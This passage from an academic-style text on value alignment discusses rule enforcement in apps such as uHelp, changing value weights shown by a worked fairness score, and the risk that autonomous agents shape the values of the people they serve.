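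For the tax software, the trigger could be an attempt to file a return, the condition that the declared income is lower than the income on record, and the response to block the return. This works for Ben, whose employer reports his wages. A rule can enforce only what the program checking it can observe, so this one misses Anna's hidden 100, which is not on any record.

Where the check works, it regiments the norm, so the assumption that agents comply holds for that action. But the check doesn't establish that the norm serves the value it is meant to serve. If the uHelp developers had enforced the original $p_1$ perfectly, the app would have turned away the members who gave the most help.

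### Values that change after someone writes them down

Even a well-chosen rule can become outdated. The single mothers who used uHelp at first counted only the balance between requests and offers towards fairness, and later added an even division of work. Suppose their community scores 0.5 on the first property, with its sign corrected, and -0.2 on the second. Its original alignment with fairness is 0.5. If we apply the new weights of 0.8 and 0.7 and divide by their sum, the alignment falls to $(0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.2)/1.5 \approx 0.17$, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

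Schwartz describes values as holding across situations, while Osman and d'Inverno think their taxonomies evolve, though not often. Part of this disagreement disappears once a value is separated from its grounding and its weight. The mothers valued fairness throughout, but its grounding changed. In other cases the weights change. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of growing concern for the environment, which may require a system to put sustainability ahead of other values.

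People sometimes act against a value they still hold. Tzeng and Dignum also imagine an employee who values honesty and whose manager tells her to withhold information from a client during a negotiation. An assistant that updated its record of her values straight away would conclude that honesty matters less to her, when she may intend to be open as soon as the negotiation ends. One that never updated the record would miss a real change in her values. The assistant could wait to see whether she returns to her old behaviour, or ask her.

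McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. On that view, a score should be dated, and somebody has to recalculate it when the values change. Recalculating it requires the right records. For example, a community that has never recorded who did which task can't work out how evenly it shared the work.

Recalculating with newly reported values has its own risk, because autonomous agents may shape human values as well as realise them, as McKinlay and colleagues mention. Suppose an app recommends only fast trains, and after a year its users say that speed matters more to them. The app's score rises, either because the app suits them or because it has led them to want what it offers. Comparing them with similar travellers who never used the app would help to show which, but the designers would have to record both groups' values before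 introducing the app.
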